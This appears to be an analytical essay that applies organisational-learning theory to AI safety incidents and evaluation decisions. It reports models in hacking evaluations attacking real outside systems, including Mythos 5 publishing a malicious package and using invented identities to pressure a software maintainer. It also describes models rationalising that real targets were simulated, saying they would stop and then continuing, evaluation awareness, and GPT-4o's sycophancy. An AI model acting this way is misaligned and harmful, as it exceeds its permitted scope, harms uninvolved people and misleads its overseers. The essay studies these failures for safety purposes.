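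Levitt and March observed that leaders blame failures on outside forces. This fits the July account reasonably well, since Anthropic placed the mistake in a partner's test environment, though it added that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It does not fit the September account, in which Anthropic moved much of the fault from the partner's environment to its own product.

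### Three models, observed once each

The July comparison could easily have led to superstitious learning, which is misplaced confidence about what caused an outcome. Anthropic could have concluded that its newer training had taught models to stop when a target turned out to be real, then carried on training the same way and expected the problem to fade.

A small example shows how easily such a lesson can arise by chance. Suppose an old, a middling and a new model all have the same probability q of stopping when they meet a real target, and each meets one once. The chance that only the newest stops is

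P = (1 − q) × (1 − q) × q = q(1 − q)²

This probability is highest when q is one third, at 4/27, or about 15%. So even if training had changed nothing, the results could look like progress about one time in seven. If only the oldest model had stopped, people might have concluded just as readily that models grow more reckless as they improve.

The observation is still some evidence of progress. If training had raised the chance of stopping from 10% in the old model to 30% and then 60%, the same pattern would appear 38% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6). That is about two and a half times the highest probability possible without progress. Someone who had thought the two accounts equally likely should now put the probability of progress at roughly 72%, which is enough to justify more tests but too weak to support optimism about the next model.

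The real data were a little richer, because Opus 4.7 ran four times and never stopped. But four independent runs without a stop are compatible with a stopping rate as high as 53%, and these four were hardly independent, since they shared one exercise and one victim. Worse, each model faced a different exercise. Opus 4.7's victim had almost the same name as its assigned target, which made it easy to mistake for part of the exercise. The internal research model encountered a company whose name had nothing to do with its task. If the two had swapped exercises, Opus 4.7, the older model, might have been the one that stopped. Repeat runs could only show this if the models swapped exercises.

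There is some evidence that organisations learn superstitiously from rare events. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, a study of corporate acquisitions in banking, found that banks which thought their earlier acquisitions had gone well tended to do worse on the next. The effect grew as banks made more acquisitions, but was weaker when their experience was more varied and when they systematically wrote down what they had learned. This is a correlation, and the banks may have bought the easiest targets first. But confident banks had several deals to learn from, whereas Anthropic had only one run in which a model had stopped.

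### Getting more out of one event

March, Sproull and Tamuz wrote their 1991 paper, *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, for organisations in this position. It recommends examining the event in more detail, interpreting it in more ways, and using hypothetical histories, which Levitt and March also describe, to explore events that did not happen. People with different jobs and interests will draw different lessons from the same event, and how much they disagree indicates how much the facts leave open.

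Anthropic did all three. To examine the Mythos 5 incident in more depth, researchers stopped the transcript at many points along its 1,881 actions and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Just after Mythos 5 committed to publishing a package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero. The model's stated view had moved in the wrong direction, because evidence that the internet was real had accumulated in the meantime.

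The researchers also looked for signs of doubt inside the model, using a tool that translates its internal activity into text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. The tool's output is sometimes false, and the researchers treated this result as weak evidence.

For a different interpretation, they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 one piece of evidence each from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered "real" for 79% of the items. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%.

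That gap probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model ignored the matter in 27% of cases. Anthropic had also told the original that it had no internet access, which gave it a fair reason to find the same evidence less convincing. Even so, the original described 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation, and Anthropic's statement became a weaker reason to do so with each real website the model visited.

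The interpreters were also not very independent of one another. Copies of a model share its blind spots, and everyone who designed or read these tests worked for the company being examined. Anthropic acknowledged that its researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. It released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study and arranged for METR to investigate separately.

### Running the histories that did not happen

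Anthropic could investigate how events might have gone differently by replaying its transcripts and counting what the models did. Most organisations can only argue about what people would have done.

Anthropic began one set of replays at the turn where the internal research model had recognised a real company and backed off. The model backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, and was still attacking when the rest ended. The researchers then changed what the model had seen, or added a sentence to its written reasoning, and again counted how often it backed off.

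| What the researchers changed | Replays in which the model backed off within ten actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Made the company look invented | 0% |
| Added a sentence asserting that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Added a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Added a sentence asserting that the situation was real | 100% |

This model seldom stopped, even in identical circumstances, although its decision to stop had looked in July like a sign of better judgement. The evidence of a real company did matter, because the model never stopped without it.

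A model with a low chance of stopping at any one turn may still have been likely to stop eventually. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs would have stopped after about 12 stretches, or 120 actions. If instead the model tends to stick with its earlier decisions, most runs might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

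Another set of replays supports part of the July account. Researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end the exercise without penalty if the environment was broken. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of the point where its assigned target disappeared. It had attacked strangers partly because its task was impossible and it had no approved way to stop.

The results for Mythos 5 fit less well with what Anthropic wrote in July. If the model attacked because it believed everything was simulated, giving it reason to doubt this should have made it attack less. Researchers replayed the run from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took out-of-scope actions stayed near 45%. In one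 replay, it wrote that it was seeing the real thing "or a very complete simulation" and went ahead anyway.

Whether Mythos 5 believed its target was real still affected what it did. When researchers inserted a line stating that the machine was on the public internet and was not a simulation, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have gone ahead unless it was nearly certain that the target was real. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. A careful person who saw even a small chance of attacking someone else's company would have checked, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test.

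Momentum may be part of the explanation. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it.

Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It usually accepted that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to access the company's systems. A record showing that the business had existed for years therefore made almost no difference. The model accessed the systems in 67% of replays with the record and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of which involved only reading pages or data, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. In July Anthropic had ranked the three models by how they responded to signs that a target was real, but that was never the main issue for Opus 4.7.

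Anthropic also placed nine models at the same decision points, a comparison the original incidents did not allow. At the point where the internal research model had turned to its neighbours' machines, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two of the oldest models in the comparison, declined to proceed about 85% of the time. The internal research model and the newer Opus 5 almost never declined. Yet Opus 5 held back every time at the key moment in Mythos 5's transcript. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the nine, held back in roughly 75 to 85% of replays at all three points. These figures show some progress, but a model's age would have been a poor predictor of its behaviour in any one exercise.

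### How far to trust a replay

Each of the three models did worst, or tied for worst, on its own transcript. One reason is that Anthropic chose to study those moments because that model had gone wrong in them, so the comparison favors the other models. Another possible reason is that a model more readily continues text it wrote itself. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models notice when someone else wrote the words attributed to them. In one of its tests, models continue 500 synthetic transcripts of serious misconduct, and a grader records separately whether they keep misbehaving and whether they admit the earlier actions were wrong.

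It makes sense to record what a model says it would do separately from what it does, because the first is a poor guide to the second. When Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it then carried on with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

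The neutral sentence in the table was a control, yet the model backed off in 14% of those replays instead of 5.5%. The difference may be chance, or the interruption itself may have made the model reconsider. An edit that moves the rate by a few percentage points therefore shows little, but the jump to 100% is far too large for chance or the interruption to explain.

Anthropic could not let its models attack the same companies again, so in replays longer than one turn, another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a stricter method to score explanations of why an AI agent failed. A reviewer names one step and a better action, and the software restores the environment to its exact state just before that step. The score is the share of replays in which the agent then completes its task. This method is possible when the developer controls the whole environment,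 which Anthropic had failed to do.

Invented responses matter more the longer a replay runs. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed the action a web-navigation agent had chosen first, then ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and only about half the words found on either page appeared on both. Two unaltered runs would also diverge somewhat. But after a few steps, a replay is mostly in situations the original run never reached, and in replays of Anthropic's incidents, those situations are generated by a model.

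Most of the replays also began late in a transcript, after the model had already spent hours on its attack. Anthropic notes that some of the misbehaviour may be a continuation of what came before, and the fading effect of the scope reminder suggests that the earlier transcript has a strong influence. The replays therefore help estimate what a model does once it has got that far, but are little help in estimating how often it does.

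For the same reason, a hundred replays from one moment provide much less evidence than a hundred separate incidents. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n is the total number of replays, m the number from each starting point, and ρ the correlation between replays that share a starting point, the effective number of independent observations is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If replays from the same moment have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred replays from one moment give about as much information about the model's general behavior as five independent observations. Ten replays from each of ten moments give about as much as 36. Investigators who want a general lesson should therefore spread their replays across many moments, and preferably across many transcripts, though three incidents provide a limited number of both.

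Finally, there were too many replays for people to read, so Anthropic used AI models to grade them and could not check every verdict by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, with good reason. If a grader wrongly reported that the model backed off in 5% of the replays where it carried on, a model that never backed off would score 5%, and the figure of 5.5% would mean almost nothing. The zeros in the table suggest that this error was not common, since it would probably have shown up there too. A rise from 11% to 88% would be clear even with a fairly inaccurate grader.

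### The case for publishing early

Nearly six weeks passed between the July post and the September assessment. If Anthropic had waited until the replays were done, its first public explanation would have been better. It could still have warned the affected organisations privately, as it did on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Going public quickly mostly benefits other developers, and Anthropic's case is the best evidence of this. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start its search two days later. OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete too, but another company could act on the bare facts without knowing why the models had behaved as they did. If OpenAI had waited for its full technical report of 26 August, Anthropic might have kept running misconfigured tests for another month.

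Many urgent fixes also make sense whether the models were honestly mistaken or reckless. By the end of August, for example, Anthropic was asking outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment was sealed, to confirm that each exercise was solvable, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). Which explanation is right matters more for slower decisions, such as how to train the next model and whether to trust it.

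Waiting would not have removed every error either. The day after the September assessment came out, Anthropic corrected its figures for how long the package had stayed online and how many systems the internal research model had entered. Since July, it had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

The main danger of an early explanation is that it can outlast the evidence for it. Levitt and March observe that organisations keep their stories despite considerable evidence against them. Somebody who read in July that the newest model had stopped by itself may never have seen the 5.5% figure. Anthropic itself does not seem to have made this mistake. It dropped the purely operational explanation within a month and ran the experiments that undermined its own encouraging comparison, so its July conclusion was more an opportunity for superstitious learning than a full case of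 it.

Anthropic could have avoided the worst error in its July post without delaying publication. It wrote that Claude "believed" the package registry was part of the simulation, but the investigators' only evidence was a transcript in which Claude wrote that it was.

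## Options dropped after bad results: the hot-stove effect

Mythos 5 was the model that published a malicious package during the July intrusions. In Anthropic's September assessment, researchers also concluded that one training decision had probably made the model more reckless. Anthropic had built exercises to teach it to stop when it could not finish a task legitimately, but left them out of training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

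Dropping a safety measure after a poor start can cause the hot-stove effect, because the company stops collecting the evidence that might change its mind. The name comes from Mark Twain, who wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

### How bad luck becomes a lasting belief

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that a learner with no dislike of risk can still end up avoiding risky and new options, simply by repeating what has worked. This gives another explanation for caution that people usually attribute to temperament or culture.

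In their model, a learner chooses again and again between options, for example a familiar one and an uncertain one. Call the probability of choosing the uncertain one P. After trying it, the learner compares the result with a target and adjusts P by a fixed fraction *a*:

- after a good result, P rises to P + *a*(1 − P)
- after a bad result, P falls to (1 − *a*)P

If P starts at 50% and *a* is 0.5, one bad result lowers P to 25% and a second lowers it to 12.5%. The rule treats good and bad results symmetrically, but after a bad result the learner tries the option less often and so is less likely to see results that would correct a mistaken judgment. After a lucky good result, the learner tries the option more often and soon discovers the mistake.

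In a simpler version, an option pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, while the alternative always pays 0. The option is therefore better by an average of 0.2 per trial. A learner keeps a running total of the option's results and permanently drops the option as soon as the total is negative.

Let h be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its starting level. Either the first trial is a loss, or it is a win and the total must then fall by one point twice. So

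h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The smaller one applies because the option gains on average, so some learners build a lead they never lose. The gambler's-ruin formula gives the same answer, 0.4/0.6. Two thirds of learners therefore abandon the better option, and 60% of those who quit do so after a single trial.

If the option instead wins only 40% of the time, every learner eventually quits, after five trials on average. Learners who overrate a bad option therefore discover their mistake, but most who try the good option quit believing it is bad and never correct that belief. If 30 AI developers each tried the good option separately, a survey would find about 20 that had tested and rejected it, and their agreement would look like strong evidence against it.

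Denrell and March found that learners become more willing to try risky and new things if they adapt slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory. But such learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. In the example, a more patient learner would quit only at a lower total.

| Total at which the learner quits | Share who abandon the good option | Average trials before dropping the bad option |
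|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67% | 5 |
| −3 | 30% | 15 |
| −5 | 13% | 25 |

*Cautious Exploitation*, a later study in the same journal, simulates organisations that choose among many options with noisy results. The organisations that did well in a wide variety of settings changed their beliefs slowly and nearly always chose their current favourite. After one bad result they rated an option lower but kept it, and after a run of bad results they dropped it. Learning slowly helped less when a single trial revealed an option's value. Learning slightly faster worked better when the options' values shifted over time. AI developers face both noisy results and options whose value shifts, since a measure that makes one model lazy may not affect the next.

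### Trying an option less often

Companies often cut back on a disappointing option without giving it up. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that cutting back is enough to cause the bias. In its example, the option's true average is zero and its results have a standard deviation of 1. The learner starts with two results, then collects ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

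This happens because later results dilute early ones, and an option that starts well is tried more often. If the first two results average +1 and ten more average zero, the overall average falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and the option is tried only once more, with a result of zero, the average rises only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad ones distort the average for longer.

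By Denrell's formula, a learner that stops completely after a bad start has an expected error of −0.235. One more trial reduces this to −0.141, and five more reduce it to −0.034. A company can therefore remove most of the bias without giving a disappointing option as many trials as a promising one.

Denrell found that giving less weight to small samples, as a fully rational learner would, only partly solves the problem. He considered Bayesian learners, who start with a reasonable expectation and revise it by the rules of probability. Their final beliefs are correct on average, but most of them still end up too pessimistic, at least when the results and the initial expectation follow normal distributions. Learners with a bad start gather little more evidence and stay slightly pessimistic, while those with a good start gather much more, which raises some estimates well above the average and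 pushes others below it.

So most developers can think poorly of a measure they tried briefly without having reasoned badly. The bias disappears if the learner decides in advance how many trials to run and completes them all, but Denrell notes that this can be wasteful when the first few results are far worse than those of the alternatives.

Experiments with individuals support the hot-stove effect well, according to Denrell. The effect helps explain, for example, why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since someone who refuses to trust strangers never learns which of them would have deserved it. He cites less evidence on organisations. One study of company executives found that the effect can explain their attitudes to risk, but did not show that it does.

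### The exercises that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5

Anthropic made the exercises by altering ordinary training tasks. Each contained a legitimate obstacle that made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few of these exercises, but staff were unsure how good the exercises were and had very little evidence that using them would help.

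Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with the exercises and one without. It also changed the second version's rewards to penalise unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and its scores were comparable to an earlier model's, Mythos Preview. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

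Anthropic changed two things at once, so the comparison could not show what the exercises did. A model that asks fewer pointless questions is more pleasant to use, so the new penalty alone might explain why employees preferred version two. Anthropic could have separated the effects of the two changes by training a version with both the exercises and the penalty, although a third full training run would have been expensive.

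The slightly worse test scores were also weak evidence that leaving out the exercises was safe. Suppose test scores vary between identical training runs with a standard deviation of s. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4s, and must exceed about 2.8s to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If leaving out the exercises worsened the average score by 2s, the observed difference would fall below that threshold about 70% of the time.

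Anthropic thus had weak evidence of harm both from the exercises and from leaving them out, and its employees' preference decided the matter. It was reasonable to consider that preference, but people who use a model every day quickly notice if it is lazy, and they may never see the rare situation in which it would act recklessly.

Safety measures are especially vulnerable to the hot-stove effect. A measure might lower usability by one point in every release and prevent a loss of 100 points in one release out of 20, for an average net gain of four points per release. After five releases, 77% of the companies using it would have seen only the drop in usability. The rest might not realise what it had prevented.

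Anthropic later ran a better experiment. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through its reinforcement learning and continued its training with a broader set of alignment exercises. They compared the result with the finished Mythos 5, which had developed from the same copy. An AI grader scored all three for biased reasoning in simulated situations, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The saved copy had a mean score of 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and the version trained with the broader set of exercises scored 2.8.

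Anthropic now describes leaving out the exercises as "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". It no longer thinks the exercises did much to make the model lazy, and it believes their absence probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned compared with newer models. In one simulated hacking test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The two models' training also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap.

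The follow-up experiment used a broader set of exercises than the few early ones Anthropic had dropped, and it compared only one finished model of each kind. It is good evidence that such exercises can reduce biased reasoning, but weaker evidence that the early versions would have done so. The early versions might have been as poor as staff feared. Denrell and March's point about new options applies here, since a first version tends to be worse than later ones could be.

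This case mainly shows the start of a hot-stove effect. Anthropic dropped a promising option on thin evidence, but later developed the exercises further and tested them again, though too late for Mythos 5. In the simple model, two thirds of learners never retry an option they have dropped.

### Nine runs out of 43

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking evaluation 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools and show what a capable attacker might do. AISI had also turned off the developers' safety filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the team ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

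In 10 of the 122 runs, the investigators found a total of 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several attempts had failed only narrowly and because of human vigilance.

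Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate of bad runs is 10% to 36%. If the true rate were 10%, nine or more bad runs would occur about one time in 40, and if it were 36%, nine or fewer would be about as unlikely.

Even that range is too narrow, because the runs were not independent. AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Later agents found and reused the public messages and accounts it left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to believe they could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. If this dependence made the 43 runs equivalent to 15 independent ones, three of them bad, the range would be 4% to 48%.

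OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two unauthorised actions, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. By the 3/n rule, their true rate could still be as high as 7%, even if all five behave alike and their runs are independent.

Before July, AISI had made the opposite mistake to the hot-stove effect. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. In Denrell and March's model, learners correct such overconfidence through bad results, and for AISI the bad result was an attack on strangers.

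### What testers lose without live access

Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI now requires staff to justify access each time and is adding finer controls over what models can reach.

Anthropic made a broader change after milder events. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways it should not have. For example, it submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the July intrusions, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

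Testers who cut off a model's internet access may underestimate what it can do. A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and adapt to what they find online. A model that fails a hacking exercise on a closed network might succeed with those resources, and a developer who relies on the low score could release it with weaker safeguards.

Testers also see less of how models behave when other people are really at risk. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not warn it of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in July. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated. The live tests exposed that gap by accident, but a closed test can expose the next one only if somebody thinks to build the right situation.

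If nobody repeats the live test, it also becomes harder to tell whether newer models are safer. Nine out of 43 would remain the latest figure, whether the next model's true rate is 1% or 50%. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external hacking evaluations and did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, to test before release. AISI later tested that model in simulations.

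Finally, even if a developer keeps its tests offline, its customers connect AI agents to real websites every day. If the developer has tried a new model only on imitation websites, the model's first mistakes on real ones will involve customers. Products have safety filters that hacking tests lack, which reduces the danger. But filters against hacking might not stop an agent from submitting the wrong form, the kind of mistake Anthropic described in October.

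### When the loss of evidence is worth it

The case for ending open access is still strong. To measure Mythos 5's rate of unauthorised action to within five percentage points, AISI would need about 250 independent runs. At the observed rate, the model would act against real people or organisations in about 53 of them. Even if the true rate were only 10%, repeating the original 43 runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one more such case. AISI couldn't justify that just to get a more precise estimate.

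The hot-stove model assumes that the learner bears its own losses, but the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in a test and gained nothing from it. The model also assumes that the learner can always recover from one more loss. If each trial of the good option in the earlier example also carried a 1% chance of losing 100 points, the option's average would fall from +0.2 to about −0.8. Learners who quit early would then be right to do so, whatever their reason. Those who continued for 50 trials would have a 60% chance of avoiding the large loss, and those who avoided it might conclude that the option is safe.

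Avoiding an option is therefore a mistake when another trial would take few resources and be easy to reverse, the early results were noisy, and the company would have used the option many times. In the original example, someone who quits after one loss gives up an expected 20 points over the next 100 trials to avoid risking one point at a time. The Mythos 5 exercises fit this description. Anthropic could have tested them on a saved copy of the model before release, as it did afterwards, and the worst likely result was wasted computing time and a lazy model that no customer would use.

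Live hacking tests with the filters off are close to the opposite case. One more trial could do serious and lasting harm to somebody outside the company, so avoiding that risk is worth losing the evidence. Developers also lose less evidence if testers can get some of the same information more safely.

AISI's own researchers showed how much they could learn offline. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) summarised the transcript of the worst run up to just before the attack. They then added evidence to the summary that the software maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from the edited summary, with software imitating the outside world. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 went on with the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked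 in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers could also compare models more precisely than a single live incident allows. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. None of this work put anyone outside AISI at risk, and it probably produced more information about why models attack than another 43 live runs would have.

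Old records are another safe source of evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed. Such a search gives AISI much more behaviour to examine without running new tests. But most of those transcripts come from other tests, and many from older models, so they provide little evidence of how a new model would behave with open access.

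Simulations may become less useful as models get better at recognising them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's audit of a later model, Mythos 5.2. Testers might therefore have the least reliable evidence about the most capable models, which would make some live testing more valuable.

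Testers can make live runs less dangerous by using a monitor that blocks harmful actions but still records what the model tried to do. AISI is building monitoring that can block actions during a test, and Anthropic now has monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Suppose a monitor blocks all of 300 recorded attempts. By the 3/n rule, it probably misses less than 1% of attempts. If a model attempts something harmful in 21% of its runs, an attempt would get past the monitor in no more than about one run in 500. This estimate assumes that new models will attempt the same kinds of things as old ones, so testers would still want tight limits on what a model can reach.

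Anthropic's suspension is harder to judge, because it covers every internal evaluation and followed events that had little impact. The reasons for AISI's decision also justify suspending hacking tests at Anthropic. But in a test where an assistant looks up train times or compares prices, a single mistake is unlikely to do serious harm, and customers will soon be using the model for those tasks. A short pause while engineers install better monitoring has little downside. If the pause has no end date, and nobody has decided what evidence would justify lifting it, the company could go on avoiding low-risk tests long after it has fixed the problem.

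## GPT-4o's flattery: a release routine trusted because it had worked

Just as a bad early result can put a company off a good option, a run of good results can do harm by giving it no reason to try anything else. This may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, despite its testers' doubts.

### The update and its reversal

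OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

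OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback and its memory of past conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes how organisations make experience manageable by splitting a problem into parts and learning about each separately. This works well if the parts rarely affect one another. But ten adjustments to a model form 45 pairs, any of which might interact, so good results for each adjustment alone are weak evidence that all ten will work well together.

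OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which scored its answers to prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions of a product, users liked the new model. But some of the expert testers, who chat with each model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", said that it "felt" slightly off.

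OpenAI already had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users, and a bad personality was not formally grounds for blocking one. Managers had to decide whether to hold back a model with good metrics because a few testers disliked it. They released the model, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, came out on 29 April and blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, dismissed it as "paper thin". OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the model without one of the changes, so the company's explanation of the cause is plausible but untested.

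There had been earlier signs of trouble, although the quick reversal made the episode look like a lapse of a few days. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the investigation, says the version that OpenAI restored in April also had problems with sycophancy. So the rollback returned users to a familiar version that was not necessarily safe.

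### How practice protects the weaker routine

Levitt and March trace the competency trap to two kinds of learning that happen at once. An organisation learns which routine to use, and also gets better at whichever one it is using. How well a routine performs therefore depends on both its potential and how much the organisation has practised it. An inferior routine that performs well enough can keep the organisation from practising a superior one.

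Suppose a familiar routine yields 6 and could reach 8 with practice, while a new one yields 4 and could reach 10. Each use closes a fifth of the gap between a routine's current yield and its potential. After n uses, the yield is

potential − (potential − starting yield) × 0.8ⁿ

| Times used | Familiar routine | New routine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
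| 10 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

With equal practice, the new routine works better than the old one after four uses. But a learner who always picks the routine that works better now will never use the new one. They choose 6 over 4, then 6.4 over 4, and end up at 8 when they could have reached 10. Unlike the hot-stove effect, this can happen without bad luck, even though the learner is right every time about which routine currently works better.

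Switching also gets harder the longer the learner waits. A learner who adopts the new routine at the start falls 3.8 points behind and makes up the loss by the ninth use. One who waits until the familiar routine yields its full 8 points falls 10.2 points behind and needs 15 uses to recover. These numbers are invented, but at OpenAI's pace of five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, 15 releases would take about three years. Levinthal and March note that rapid turnover among decision-makers leads them to give such distant gains even less weight.

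The trap is easier to escape if people learn the new routine quickly, because a short trial is then enough. If each use closed half the gap, the new routine would pass 8 after two uses. Choosing between routines quickly makes the trap harder to escape, because the learner commits to one before giving the other a fair trial. An organisation can also escape by raising its target. If the target is 9, the familiar routine can never succeed, and people have to look for something else.

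Levinthal and March also describe the opposite problem, a failure trap, in which an organisation drops each new idea before getting enough practice to make it work, then tries another, which fails for the same reason. A developer that redesigned its release process after every embarrassment could fall into this trap.

*Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) shows that foresight does not fully prevent competency traps. It studies learners who plan ahead and optimally balance trying new things against using what they know. Even these learners come to prefer options that start well and get worse over equally valuable ones that start badly and improve. A company can therefore neglect a slow starter even if nobody was careless.

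### A trap, commercial pressure or a missing test

OpenAI's routine was to release a model that did well in offline tests and user trials. It had refined these measures over many updates, and they gave managers clear numbers to compare. OpenAI could instead have let testers' doubts stop a release even when the numbers were good.

This case fits the competency trap model only in part. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who spend significant time with each new model, but the company had not practised acting on their doubts. That includes turning a remark like "slightly off" into something a manager can weigh against a successful trial. A competency trap also requires a superior alternative. The testers' doubts were right in April 2025, but one release can't establish that they would have been the better guide over many releases.

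A looser definition of "competence traps" fits this case better. In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, Argyris and Schön use the term for organisations that stick with a successful pattern after conditions have changed, and mention General Motors and IBM as examples. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Asking users whether they liked an answer may have worked reasonably well when they mostly wanted help with code or homework, but someone who asks whether to stop taking their medication may like a harmful answer.

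The simplest explanation is that OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process. The A/B test could not fill the gap, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used such ratings to help judge it. A model that had learned to flatter in training would also do well in the test, and a larger trial would only have measured the same thing more precisely.

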